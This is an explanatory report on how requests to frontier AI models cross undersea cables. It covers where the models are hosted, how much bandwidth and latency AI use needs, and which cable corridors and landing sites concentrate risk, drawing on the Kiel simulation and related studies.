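# Undersea cable chokepoints and cross-border access to frontier AI

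## How does a request reach an AI model in another country?

Undersea cables are fibre-optic lines, about as thick as a garden hose, that lie on the seabed and carry almost all data between continents. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time, runs in data centres in fairly few countries. People elsewhere send their requests abroad, and for much of the world the requests and answers travel through undersea cables. Three American companies make most frontier models: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (the GPT models behind ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference, and a country whose data centres do this is a host state.

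*Digital Chokepoints* (Porcellacchia, Trebesch and Wache, 2026) counts about 500 cables that carry almost all intercontinental data. TeleGeography's *The State of the Network* (2026) counts more than 670 cable systems, probably because it includes some that stay within one country. A cable system is one undersea cable with its branches, landing stations and equipment, which companies usually name and own as a unit. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, estimates that 99% of international data traffic goes by cable. Munga (2026) uses this figure in *The UN's AI Agenda Must Prioritize Undersea Cables* to argue that talks on AI should include cables.

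Content, cloud and AI companies, mainly Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, used 75% of the world's international capacity in 2025, according to Mauldin (2026) in *Connecting the AI Revolution*. This figure doesn't measure AI demand, because these companies also move video, social media posts and cloud backups, and Mauldin considers it impossible to separate out the AI part. Three kinds of traffic share the same fibres: general internet traffic such as films and messages, requests to AI models and their answers, and transfers between companies' own data centres. A cable cut can affect them to quite different degrees.

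### From a phone in Nairobi to the far shore

When a student in Nairobi types a question into an AI app, the app encrypts the text, the phone sends it by radio to the nearest mast, and the mobile operator's network carries it to equipment in the city. Failures at this stage have limited effects. If the mast fails, the student can switch to Wi-Fi. If the operator's whole network fails, only its customers lose service.

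The question then travels some 450 km over land fibre to Mombasa, where most of Kenya's undersea cables come ashore. A landing station is the building where a cable joins the land network. It houses the equipment that sends light down the fibres and feeds electricity into the cable. Several cables may share a building or a stretch of beach. A fire or long power failure at a landing station can stop traffic on cables that are undamaged on the seabed.

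Inside the station, the terminal equipment turns the incoming signal into pulses of laser light. It gives each stream of data its own wavelength so that dozens of streams can share a fibre, and matching equipment on the far shore separates them again. When a part fails, the owner typically loses some of the wavelengths until a technician fits a spare. The equipment installed at the two ends also determines how much of a cable's capacity is usable. Porcellacchia and colleagues call this the lit capacity and distinguish it from the potential capacity, which is the theoretical maximum. Figures for potential capacity are easier to find, so commonly cited figures tend to overstate what a cable actually carries.

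The fibres in an undersea cable come in pairs, one fibre for each direction. A recent cable may hold eight to twenty-four pairs, and a large company often owns a whole pair. A fault in one pair affects only the companies that use it, but an anchor that snags the cable usually cuts every pair.

Light fades as it travels through the cable, so every 60 to 100 km a repeater, a sealed metal cylinder full of amplifiers, boosts it. Repeaters get their power from shore through a copper conductor inside the cable. They can't be repaired on the seabed, so when one fails, the fiber pairs it serves stay out of service until a ship hauls that stretch of cable to the surface. A cut also breaks the conductor, but engineers can often feed power from both ends and keep the cable working up to the break on each side.

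Kenya's cables run north towards the Gulf and the Red Sea, or south towards South Africa. A transit state is any state whose waters or land a cable crosses on the way. Egypt is the best-known example, since cables between the Red Sea and the Mediterranean cross the country by land. The route ends at another landing station, where land fibre picks up the request and carries it to the data centre. Land fibre breaks often, but repair crews can drive to the fault.

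The companies that carry a request vary by region. TeleGeography found that content and cloud companies accounted for at least 80% of demand across the Atlantic, across the Pacific and within Asia at the end of 2024, while ordinary internet carriers still drove demand between Europe and Sub-Saharan Africa. A request from Nairobi is therefore more likely than one from London to travel much of the way on a telecoms carrier's capacity. At some hub, the request will usually pass to a private network. Cloud companies run their own backbones that bypass the public internet, and Brodsky (2026) finds in *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps* that these carry a growing share of international traffic. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on the big cloud companies for worldwide reach, though Mauldin reports that both are building private networks to link their most important data centres.

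### Inside the data centre

A request must be decrypted before it reaches the model, which needs readable text. This can happen in the data centre that houses the chips, or much earlier. For requests sent to its worldwide address, Google Cloud ends the customer's encrypted session as close to the customer as it can, then routes the request onwards. For customers who choose OpenAI's US or European address, OpenAI says a contractor, Cloudflare, decrypts the traffic inside the chosen region. If the servers that decrypt requests fail, the requests never reach the chips.

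Other servers check who sent the request and pick a group of chips that hold the model and have spare capacity. The chips process the question as tokens, units of text that average a little under one English word, and generate the answer one token at a time. The first words can start back towards Nairobi before the model has finished, possibly by a different route. A plain-text exchange uses far less data than a video.

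Losing one data centre need not affect the student much if the company can use others. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a feature that automatically spreads requests over data centres in several places to get more work out of its chips. *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) reports that AWS extended this feature to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in August.

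A country could lose an AI service when its cables fail, even if the chips that run the model are on its own soil, because login and routing may depend on servers abroad. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* explains that organisations that buy ChatGPT can ask OpenAI to keep inference within a chosen region, but that authentication and routing may still happen outside it.

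### Where the models run in late 2026

Cloud and AI companies group their data centres into regions and publish which models they commit to running in each. These commitments are the best public evidence of where frontier AI runs, but a company can promise to store a customer's data in a country without promising to run the model there.

As of late November 2026, OpenAI let API customers store data in ten regions but could run inference in only three: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. The other seven (Australia, Canada, Japan, India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom) offered only storage. A hospital in Seoul that picks the South Korean option has its data stored there, but its requests may still be processed abroad. OpenAI also limited regional inference for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra to the United States and Europe. In the Emirates it listed three older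 models, the newest of them GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-6 Astra, which customers could keep within the United States, was not on the Emirates list.

According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, the company's own service had two settings for where inference runs, "us" and "global". The default, "global", allows inference in any available geography. Customers who want Claude to run in a specific place outside the United States have to buy it through a cloud company. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists the United States, Europe, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Australia as places where cloud customers can run Claude. It mentions Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, but not the newer Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which reached Google's platform in September, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. For Claude Fable 5.1, a model from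 the top of Anthropic's range, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives an address that routes requests within the United States, but none that keeps a request in a single region.

Google Cloud lists processing commitments for its Gemini models in the United States, the European Union (with separate entries for France, Germany and the Netherlands), the United Kingdom, Canada, Brazil, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, but none in Africa or the Middle East. Google does have addresses in the Middle East, but in May 2026 Google Cloud described the models there as older, with no guarantee of where the processing happens.

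Even countries on Google's list wait for the newest models. Hamamoto (2026), in *Vertex AI in the Tokyo Region*, checked Google's tables on 6 September and found that Gemini 3.8 Flash had no regional address in any of the seven Asia-Pacific locations. Seven of 37 Google models were available at the Tokyo address. Google committed to processing requests in Japan for eight table entries, which only partly overlapped with those seven models. The commitment sometimes covered only one version of a model. For example, Google would process Gemini 2.5 Flash in Japan for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, but made no such promise for the version that accepts a million.

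The newest models are not available from every region. Hamamoto attributes this to supply, since chips are scarce and a company can launch a model faster and run it more reliably from a few large sites. Prices are consistent with this explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge 10% more for newer models when a customer requires inference to run in a particular place, and Anthropic charges this premium even for the United States, where it has plenty of capacity. The premium compensates the company for losing the freedom to use whichever chips are idle.

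The table sorts places by whether these companies commit to running a model there, as of autumn 2026.

| Place | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, including GPT-6 Astra | Yes, including Fable 5.1 | Yes |
| European Union | Yes, up to GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes, through cloud companies | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Up to GPT-5.6 | None listed | None listed |
| Japan, India, Singapore, South Korea, Australia | Storage only | Some models, through cloud companies | Some models |
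| Canada | Storage only | Some models, through Amazon | Some models |
| United Kingdom | Storage only | None listed separately | Some models |
| Brazil | None listed | None listed | Some models |
| Taiwan | None listed | Older models, through Google | None listed |
| Kenya and the rest of Africa; most of Latin America, the Middle East and Central Asia | None listed | None listed | None listed |

This classification excludes China, because the three companies do not offer these models there and China runs its own. Microsoft also sells GPT models from its own cloud, which has data centres in South Africa, so an older GPT model may well run in Africa. The European Union counts as a host only as a bloc. A request from Malta or Cyprus that stays "in Europe" still reaches the model by undersea cable.

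Companies may also run models in places not covered by their commitments, so a request to a worldwide address can end up almost anywhere the company has chips. Kenyan customers can use that address, often for the newest models, but they can't choose where their requests go. On Google's service, they can't know either. Google Cloud told customers in an earlier version of its documentation that they could neither control nor know which region would handle a request. This makes it hard for the Kenyan government to work out which cables the country's AI use depends on.

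### When a cable becomes a chokepoint

Writers on cables often use "chokepoint" for any spot where many lines run close together. Work on economic coercion uses the term more strictly. In their 2019 article on weaponized interdependence, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch other countries' traffic or shut them out. Porcellacchia and colleagues draw on that article and later economics to set three conditions for a chokepoint: the target depends heavily on a point in a network, an outsider controls or influences that point, and the target has few substitutes for it. Influence is a looser requirement than legal authority, so the outsider could be a hostile navy or a fishing boat with its anchor down, as well as a regulator.

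Much of the route from Nairobi fails this test, because the phone mast has neighbours that can take over and the landing station in Mombasa is under Kenya's own authority. A single undersea cable is harder to judge. Porcellacchia and colleagues estimate that removing any one cable from the world network would have almost no effect, because operators reroute traffic. Munga notes that where networks are thin, as in much of Africa, one fault can cause an outage lasting days or even weeks. Both can be right, because the effect of losing a cable depends on how many others a country has and whether they run through the same water. Great Britain had 60 cables in 2023, and South Korea had 10. Satellites offer little backup, since one modern cable can carry more data than the 7,000 satellites SpaceX had in orbit in 2025 combined.

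The data centre meets all three conditions because Kenya depends on it for frontier AI, has no equivalent at home except a weaker open model, and has no authority over it. Access can be cut off without any cable being involved. US export controls halted access to two Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026, and users regained access to Fable 5 only on 1 July, according to Classmethod's *利用再開された「Claude Fable 5」をAmazon Bedrockで検証してみた* (2026), a post by a Japanese engineering firm.

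## How much capacity and speed does AI use need from a cable?

A request that crosses the sea depends on the route's capacity, which is how much data can pass per second, and its latency, which is the time a signal takes to travel to a destination and back. Some traffic that AI companies create moves huge amounts of data, but the requests people send mostly don't, contrary to a common explanation for AI's dependence on undersea cables.

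### Text, agents, voice and video

English text takes about four bytes per token. A model that writes 50 tokens a second, far faster than anyone reads, therefore produces about 200 bytes a second, or 1.6 kilobits per second (kbps).

Chat services usually send each token in a separate message, along with identifiers and formatting that the app needs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates this packaging at about 200 bytes per token. At fifty messages a second, that comes to 10,000 bytes per second, or 80 kbps, fifty times the size of the text itself. This figure is on the high side, because services sometimes put a few tokens in one message.

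At that rate, an answer of 500 tokens is about 100 kilobytes. A million people receiving answers at the same time would need 80 Gbps, and one of the dozens of wavelengths in a fibre pair can carry 100 Gbps or more. If all of Kenya's roughly 55 million people did this at once, they would need about 4.4 Tbps, perhaps a quarter of what one good fibre pair can carry.

Agents use more capacity. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly to complete a task, such as fixing a software bug. Models generally keep no memory between calls, so the agent resends its instructions, the files it has read and the results so far. If this context is 100,000 tokens long, each call sends 400 kilobytes. An agent that makes one call every ten seconds sends 320 kbps on average, and a run of 200 calls sends 80 megabytes.

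Someone who starts ten such runs every working day would send about 18 gigabytes a month. The average smartphone used 22 gigabytes a month at the end of 2025, according to the network equipment maker Ericsson (2026), so a heavy user of agents can generate about as much traffic as a second phone. Some AI services reduce this traffic by storing the context, so the agent sends only what is new. If the agent runs on a server near the model, only the task and the result cross the sea.

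Compressed speech takes roughly 30 kbps in each direction, which is less than streamed text takes when the extra data sent with it is included. A developer who sends uncompressed audio at 24,000 samples a second and 16 bits per sample needs 384 kbps.

Video needs much more capacity. Ericsson estimates that a phone on an HD video call sends 1–3 megabits per second (Mbps). Smartglasses that stream a camera feed to an AI model need 1–10 Mbps and typically send eight times as much as they receive.

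The table shows how many people could do each of these things at once over 100 Gbps, about one wavelength.

| Use | Assumption | Data rate per person | People at once on 100 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a streamed answer | 50 tokens a second, one per message | 80 kbps | 1,250,000 |
| Talking to a model | Compressed speech | 30 kbps each way | 3,300,000 |
| Running an agent | 100,000 tokens resent every ten seconds | 320 kbps | 310,000 |
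| Showing a model live video | HD phone camera | 1–3 Mbps | 33,000–100,000 |
| Wearing AI smartglasses | Continuous camera feed | 1–10 Mbps | 10,000–100,000 |

Smartglasses are the most demanding use here, but few people own them, and those who do don't stream all day. In Ericsson's medium scenario for how AI devices might affect a city's mobile network by 2031, 7% of residents use AI glasses for 28 minutes a day. In a city of five million, about the size of Nairobi, an average of about 6,800 pairs would be streaming at once. At 5 Mbps each, they would send 34 Gbps in total. Even if the evening peak were three times higher, a couple of wavelengths on a cable would be enough.

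Ericsson is mainly concerned about the radio link between phone and mast, where operators have set aside most of the capacity for downloads. Uploads are easier to fit into a cable. The two fibres in a pair have equal capacity, so a country that mostly downloads has spare capacity on the outgoing fibre.

### AI's share of today's traffic

Ericsson's *GenAI's impact on network data traffic today* (2025) measured one operator's mobile traffic to 21 AI apps over a week in April 2025, in a country where most people have expensive phones. The apps accounted for 0.06% of the data. When Ericsson repeated the exercise in the autumn of 2026, the share was 0.31%, according to The Bubble's *Ericsson Mobility Report November 2026* (2026), a reprint of the company's press release. For comparison, video was expected to make up 77% of all mobile data at the end of 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Global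 mobile data traffic up 22% in Q3* (2026).

The 2026 survey's longer list of 29 apps seems to explain little of the fivefold rise, because ChatGPT, which was in both surveys, grew at a similar rate. It accounted for 60% of AI traffic in 2025 and, according to IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson’s Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* (2026), about 70% in 2026. Its share of all mobile data therefore rose about sixfold, from about 0.04% to 0.22%.

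AI's share of undersea cable traffic may differ from 0.31% for several reasons. Ericsson warns that other operators may see different growth. The measurement leaves out AI features inside ordinary apps, and it misses offices, where people probably run most agents over fixed lines. It also counts data that never crosses the sea. Video companies keep copies of popular films and clips on servers inside many countries, whereas AI models generate each answer on request, often abroad. If local copies supplied 80% of an operator's mobile data and the rest, including all AI traffic, came from overseas, AI would make up about 1.6% of the data that crosses the sea, which is still small but five times the headline figure.

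What people make with AI affects traffic more than how many people use it. In the 2025 survey, Gemini had the most users, and each used about 2 megabytes a month, or about twenty answers of 500 tokens. The heaviest tenth of Gemini users used only about 9 megabytes. Users of Invideo AI, an app for making videos, averaged 504 megabytes, almost all of it downloads.

The forecasts depend on whether people take up such heavier uses. IEEE Techblog reports two Ericsson scenarios in which AI accounts for 8% or 20% of the growth in mobile traffic to 2031. Ericsson expects total traffic to roughly double, so AI would make up around 4% or 10% of the total in 2031. The higher scenario is somewhat doubtful. In 2019 Ericsson forecast 160 exabytes of mobile data a month for 2025 (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), but the actual figure was 146. The company attributes the shortfall partly to new devices,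 including augmented-reality headsets, selling less than expected. Its AI scenarios also depend on people buying glasses and other devices that few own today.

### Traffic between data centres

AI companies also move copies of models, training data, backups, and computing work between their own sites. A single transfer can be far larger than what users send. If a model takes up one terabyte, one copy contains as much data as ten million answers of 500 tokens. A company that moves a petabyte (a thousand terabytes) of training data to another continent in a day needs about 93 Gbps for the whole day, which is more than the capacity a million people would use while reading answers.

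Companies copy a model only when they release a new version or open a new site, so the copies use little capacity on average. Ten one-terabyte copies a month come to about 30 Mbps. Moving datasets and computing jobs between sites probably uses more. Mauldin reports that Google moves jobs between data centres around the world to use available power and chips. This makes it harder to separate traffic between data centres from users' requests, which also travel over these companies' private networks.

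There are no public figures for how much of this traffic comes from AI, and Mauldin doesn't think anyone can separate it out. TeleGeography forecasts that the capacity in use worldwide will grow by 24% a year from 2025 to 2035, which compounds to between eight and nine times the 2025 level. It forecasts only slightly faster growth, ninefold, for content, cloud and AI companies. Mauldin cautions against attributing the growth to AI, because demand from these companies' other services is still rising too.

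Companies that move AI data between continents need huge bandwidth, and services that make or analyse video on a large scale may come to need it too. A student, hospital or ministry that sends text needs a working path to a model abroad, but that path can have little capacity. A surviving link of 10 Gbps could carry answers to 125,000 people at once if nothing else were using it, and text needs little enough capacity to go by satellite. In practice, films and backups compete for the same link. Many transfers between data centres can wait until the next day, but a person asking a question usually can't wait that long.

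### How much delay a detour adds

When a cable fails, operators often send its traffic over a longer route. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in glass, but about 150 km per millisecond is more realistic after allowing for equipment along the way and cables that don't follow the shortest line. At that speed, an extra 10,000 km adds about 67 milliseconds in each direction, or about 130 milliseconds per round trip.

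Whether users would notice the delay from a cable detour depends on how long the model takes. Cisco's *A Day in the Life of a Prompt* (2026) gives an example in which a user waits about 350 milliseconds for the first token. The request spends 120 milliseconds in a queue, because data centres group requests to keep their chips busy. Splitting the text into tokens takes 10 milliseconds, processing the prompt takes 180, and the network accounts for the remaining 40. A detour would raise the total to about 480 milliseconds.

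Cisco's example fits a user who lives fairly near the model. At 150 km per millisecond, a signal can reach a data centre at most 3,000 km away and return in 40 milliseconds. Nairobi is more than 6,000 km from Frankfurt in a straight line, so for a user in Nairobi the signal's round trip alone takes at least 80 milliseconds.

A detour over a longer cable route delays every token of an answer by the same amount, so the answer starts later but then arrives at the same speed. The total time for a long answer depends far more on how fast the model generates tokens.

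The table combines Cisco's 350 milliseconds with writing speeds it lists for three models from before autumn 2026. The last two columns are for an agent that makes 200 calls in a row and receives 200 tokens from each.

| Model and time per token | 500-token answer | Added by detour | 200-call agent | Added by detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, about 24 ms | 12.3 seconds | 1% | 17 minutes | 3% |
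| GPT-5.4, about 12 ms | 6.3 seconds | 2% | 9 minutes | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B on very fast chips, about 0.5 ms | 0.6 seconds | 23% | 1.5 minutes | 30% |

The detour delays the agent 200 times, which adds about 27 seconds in every row. Few people would notice this with a slow model, but with the fastest chips it makes the job nearly a third longer. The percentages are probably too high for agents that handle a lot of context, because long prompts take more time to process than Cisco's example allows. Agents also spend time on work that a detour doesn't affect, such as running tests.

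Cisco did a similar calculation for an agent that makes 100 calls with 50 milliseconds of delay in each direction, which adds ten seconds. That is 10% or less of the model's working time on most current hardware, but 25% to 45% on the fastest. Cisco concludes that network delay, which has mattered little so far, will matter more as chips get faster and agents make more calls, and that companies will have to run models closer to users. Cisco sells network equipment and would benefit from such a shift. Its numbers are worked examples, not measurements of real agents. The arithmetic is sound if the calls run one after another, but an agent that makes several calls at the same time waits for the network only once for all of them.

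Large contexts can make the delay longer than either calculation suggests. Over a new connection, internet software typically sends about 15 kilobytes, waits for confirmation, and doubles the amount each time, so a 400-kilobyte context takes about five round trips. The detour then adds 670 milliseconds per call instead of 130, or more than two minutes over 200 calls. Agents can avoid much of this delay by keeping a connection open and busy. AI companies can also reduce it by ending the user's connection at a nearby site, as Google does, so that the slow start happens over a short distance and the company's own network covers the rest.

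People would notice a detour soonest when talking to an AI model by voice. The International Telecommunication Union advises keeping the delay on phone calls below 150 milliseconds in each direction. A 10,000 km detour takes up 67 of those milliseconds before the model begins to process what the caller said. Callers would hear longer pauses and interrupt the model more often, but the conversation would still work.

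Running the agent next to the model is an easier solution than the one Cisco proposes. All 200 calls then stay inside the data centre, and the user waits for the detour only once. This doesn't work as well for agents that have to act on the user's own computer or control machinery on site, since each step requires a round trip across the sea.

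## Which routes and countries are most exposed?

A text request uses little bandwidth and can take a longer route, so a country loses access to AI models abroad mainly when it loses every path to them at once. The number of cables matters less than whether one anchor, earthquake or navy could break most of them together. A cable map shows where the cables run, but not how much traffic each carries or where that traffic would go if the cable broke.

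Porcellacchia and two colleagues, all with posts at the Kiel Institute, a German economics research centre, estimate both by simulating the world's network. The Kiel model is meant for rare, large disruptions, not for the single faults that operators routinely handle.

### How the Kiel model works

The researchers compiled a database of all 1,773 known international undersea cable systems since 1850 and simulated the network as it stood in 2023. Owners rarely publish a cable's exact path, so the team reconstructed each one as the cheapest route over the seabed between its landing points. Across 604 systems, the median reconstructed length was 3% more than the owner's declared length. No complete map exists of the land links between countries, so the team tried 9,690 combinations and kept the one that best predicted measured latencies between cities, which cut the typical error from 46 milliseconds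 to 30.

For each pair of countries, the researchers took TeleGeography's estimate of the capacity the two use to exchange data at peak times, leaving out data that only passes through. The model sends each of these flows along the path with the lowest latency. Latency grows with distance, at 150 km per millisecond, and with congestion:

t = t₀ × [1 + α × (traffic ÷ capacity)^β]

t is the latency of a link, t₀ is its latency when empty, α is about 0.24 and β is about 2. Compared with an empty cable, latency is 6% higher on a half-full cable, 24% higher on a full one, and about twice as high on one carrying twice its capacity. The researchers assumed the doubling at twice capacity and estimated the rest from the daily rhythm of internet use, since latency rises slightly when it is evening in the countries that share a route. The best path for one flow depends on where all the others go, so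 the computer repeats the assignment until no flow could gain by switching.

Suppose countries A and B exchange 80 units of data. They can use a short cable, with a latency of 80 milliseconds when empty, or a longer one, with a latency of 120 milliseconds when empty. Each cable can carry 100 units, and the longer one already carries 50 units between other countries. If all 80 units take the short cable, its latency is 80 × (1 + 0.24 × 0.8²), or 92 milliseconds. The longer cable's latency is 127 milliseconds, so none of the data moves to it.

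If the short cable breaks, the long one has to carry 130 units, and its latency rises to 120 × (1 + 0.24 × 1.3²), or 169 milliseconds. Data between A and B then takes 83% longer. Data between the other countries takes 33% longer, although their cable is undamaged.

The researchers define a country's vulnerability as the income it would lose if a given set of cables disappeared and traffic rerouted. They treat data from abroad as something firms use in production, like labour or machines, and they count delay as a cost because it wastes workers' time. The loss, as a share of income, is roughly

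−[η ÷ (ρ − 1)] × ln[Σ s × r^(1 − ρ)]

The sum covers every country that supplies a given country's data, including itself. For each supplier, s is its share of the data and r is the new latency divided by the old. η and ρ are the same for all countries. η, about 0.5, is how strongly output depends on data, and ρ, between 2.5 and 3.5, is how easily firms can replace data from one country with data from another. If A gets 30% of its data from B and ρ is 3, the detour in the example costs A about 6% of its income, and losing B's data altogether costs about 8.5%.

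A 6% loss of income from an extra 77 milliseconds of delay is hard to believe. The size of the loss depends mostly on η, which Porcellacchia and colleagues inferred from how much more telecoms monopolies charge for international access than competitive firms do. Telecoms spending is only about 1.3% of GDP, and using that figure for η would make every loss nearly forty times smaller. They consider 1.3% a lower bound because it leaves out workers' time, and they put the plausible range for η at 0.31 to 0.59. Changing η scales every country's loss by about the same factor, so the ranking of places is more reliable than the size of the losses.

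### How well the model matches real traffic

The researchers checked the predicted routes against traceroutes, which record the machines a packet of data passes through. For pairs of cities with at least five traceroutes, 54% of the cables the model predicted appeared in the traceroutes, compared with 14% for random guesses among cables in the same region. The model therefore often picks the wrong cable for a particular pair. This probably matters less for a whole corridor, a narrow stretch of sea that many cables run through, because data that takes a neighbouring cable through the same strait still counts toward the corridor's total.

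Data on lit capacity, the capacity operators have switched on, gave the model weaker support. If the model is right, operators should switch on more of a cable's potential capacity where it predicts heavier use. Across 46 cable systems, they did so only slightly, and the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed systems with doubtful capacity figures.

The team also tested whether the approach identifies the telegraph cables that Britain and Germany cut in the two world wars. A cable carrying one standard deviation more of the enemy's traffic was more than twice as likely to be cut in a given year. This supports using the measure to find cables an attacker would want to cut, though a navy choosing targets today would have better information than the model uses.

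### The busiest corridors

| Corridor | Cables | Share of global traffic on the 15 largest cables | Share on all cables |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Channel and British approaches | 44 | 24.4% | 25.0% |
| US East Coast shelf, New York to Virginia | 32 | 19.8% | 20.4% |
| Strait of Malacca and Singapore | 29 | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| Sicily Strait and central Mediterranean | 32 | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Suez, Mediterranean side | 13 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
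| Around Taiwan | 17 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Red Sea | 17 | 6.5% | 6.5% |

The shares can't be added together, because data from Singapore to London may pass through several of these corridors. They also show how much traffic would need another route after a cut, which is more than would be lost.

Porcellacchia and colleagues point out that most of these chokepoints are passages that ships have depended on for centuries. Limn's *Chokepoints* notes that politics, as well as geography, makes it difficult to route cables elsewhere, since each alternative crosses somebody's waters or land.

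The number of cables in a corridor is a poor guide to its spare capacity. In the English Channel, fifteen cables carry 24.4% of global traffic and the other 29 together carry 0.6%. If an attacker cut the fifteen, the rest might have too little capacity to replace them. *The United Kingdom's Subsea Infrastructure* (Malcolm and Chapsos, 2026) also finds that a few cables carry much of Britain's international data. Coventry University (2025) reports that a British parliamentary committee raised the same concern about new high-capacity cables, warning of a "small set of high-value targets". The committee still considered the current risk of severe disruption low, and the UK government told its inquiry that Britain's cables are collectively resilient.

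The researchers also divide the sea into cells of about 200 by 200 km and measure each cell's share of traffic in two ways, which give different results. For their world map, they split each cable's traffic equally among the cells it crosses, so the shares add up to 100%. The cell with the largest share on this map, 8.2%, is in the Irish Sea, probably because a short cable between Britain and Ireland crosses only one or two cells and adds most of its traffic there.

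The corridor figures include each cable's full traffic. By this measure, a cell off New York with 18 cables carries 10.4% of global traffic. Cells at the Singapore Strait and the Dover Strait carry 7.6% each, and the Dover Strait cell has only eight cables. Full traffic is the better measure of what an attack on one place would interrupt. The 8.2% and 10.4% figures aren't comparable.

### Losing one cable or a whole stretch of sea

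In the model, removing a single cable causes almost no loss worldwide, though the loss is slightly larger for some cables between Europe and Asia that run through the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean. Removing every cable in a cell causes large losses in some places, and the highest are in the Strait of Malacca, in the Red Sea and around Suez, and on the shallow plateau east of Newfoundland. Losses are small in the East and South China Seas and the Pacific, because data can switch to many other cables that run well apart.

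The harm from a cable cut depends on the available alternatives as well as the traffic. Seventeen cables run through the Red Sea and seventeen around Taiwan, and each group carries between 6% and 7% of global traffic. Yet losing a cell in the Red Sea does much more harm worldwide than losing one in the seas around China. A war could spread over many cells, though, and a simulation of a wider cable war in the South China Sea also produces heavy losses.

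The world map of losses also understates the harm to small, poor countries, because the researchers weight each country's loss by its GDP. If a country with a GDP of $1 billion lost a tenth of its income, it would add about 0.0001 percentage points to the world loss. A cell that isolates several island states can therefore look harmless on the map. When Porcellacchia and colleagues look at countries one by one, they find that island and remote economies face the largest risks.

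Ranking cables by the likelihood of sabotage gives a different result. The China Strategic Risks Institute scored Pacific cables for a commission of the US Congress by water depth, shipping traffic, ownership, closeness to Chinese maritime claims and links to Taiwan. CircleID's *Google and Meta Undersea Cables Rank Among Pacific's Most Vulnerable to Sabotage* reports that the institute found Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines particularly exposed. Both rankings can be right, because a cable near Taiwan may be easy to attack and essential to Taiwan's own connections even if the rest of the world can do without it.

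### Where the cables come ashore

Porcellacchia and colleagues count 10 international cables for South Korea in 2023, 14 for Taiwan, 28 for Japan and 60 for Great Britain. Malcolm and Chapsos count about 64 for the whole United Kingdom in 2026. Broadband India Forum's *Securing subsea cables* (2025) gives 23 for India, 41 for Singapore and 111 for the United States, including cables still under construction.

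The number of cables can mislead, as in India, where most land on one stretch of coast. Broadband India Forum's *Key Takeaways BIF GDIP 1st Intl Subsea Cable Systems Conference* (2025) found that 15 of the 17 cables then in operation landed within 6 km of each other at Versova, in Mumbai. Digi.no's *13 indiske kabler lander på samme sted*, a Norwegian summary of a BBC report from September 2026, puts at least 13 of 18 cables on the same stretch. Those 13 carry 95% of India's traffic to Europe, Africa and West Asia. The headline of Free Press Journal's *95% of India's International Data Passes Through One Mumbai Beach* (2026) applies the figure to all of India's international data, but the article's summary limits it to those three regions.

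India also has landing stations at Chennai, on the opposite coast, and at Cochin, Tuticorin and Trivandrum in the south, so losing Versova would sharply reduce capacity without cutting the country off. According to Broadband India Forum, the lit capacity of India's cables was 138 Tbps in 2025. At 80 kbps per reader, a tenth of that could carry streamed answers to about 170 million people at once, if nothing else were using it. Text requests would probably still get through after a disaster at Versova, provided that operators kept some capacity for them alongside heavier traffic such as films and backups.

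Regulation encourages this clustering. Aruna Sundararajan, a former head of India's telecoms department, told the BBC that a new landing station in the country can need around 50 clearances from at least 16 ministries. *#178 India's internet has a shelf life* (Sen, 2026) quotes her and adds that 11 of India's 18 cables will approach the end of their working lives within five years, while only four new ones are due by 2029. Old cables fail more often, so India may have fewer working alternatives when it needs them.

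Britain has a milder version of the problem. Malcolm and Chapsos note that some British landing stations serve several cables, that stations are easier to reach than the deep sea, and that some island communities depend on a single connection. The parliamentary committee wants the security agencies to make operators harden every landing station against state-backed sabotage. According to ISPreview's *Cross Party Inquiry Finds UK Unprepared for Disruption to Subsea Fibre Cables* (2025), the committee also wants each operator to have an emergency repair plan within twelve months.

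### Routes that look separate but aren't

A bank or ministry that wants a reliable connection usually buys two from different companies. Engineers then check that the routes share no network and no link between routers, but this check can't show whether the two companies lease fibres in the same cable or whether their cables come ashore on the same beach. *Disjoint in Name Only* (Sahoo and Acharya, 2026) calls this gap illusory resilience.

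Shared faults can greatly increase the time a customer spends offline. Suppose a customer has two connections, each out of service for ten days a year. If their faults are unrelated, both will be down at once for an average of about six and a half hours a year. If two of the ten days come from events that break both, the customer will be offline for a little over two days a year, about eight times as long.

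Sahoo and Acharya looked for public signs of such shared risks. They compared 68 cable systems in twelve corridors, checking whether each pair in the same corridor had landing points within a zone of 25 km.

| Corridor | Pairs of cable systems that share a landing zone |
|---|---|
| East Asia; India–Gulf | 100% |
| Red Sea; Australia | 81% |
| East Africa | 71% |
| Caribbean; Baltic | 67% |
| West Africa | 57% |
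| Transpacific | 52% |
| Southeast Asia | 50% |
| US–South America | 40% |
| Transatlantic | 31% |

For comparison, about 10% of pairs from different corridors share a zone. The 100% figures are each based on only six pairs. Of the 68 systems, eleven land near Tuas in Singapore, eleven near Chikura in Japan, and eight near Jeddah.

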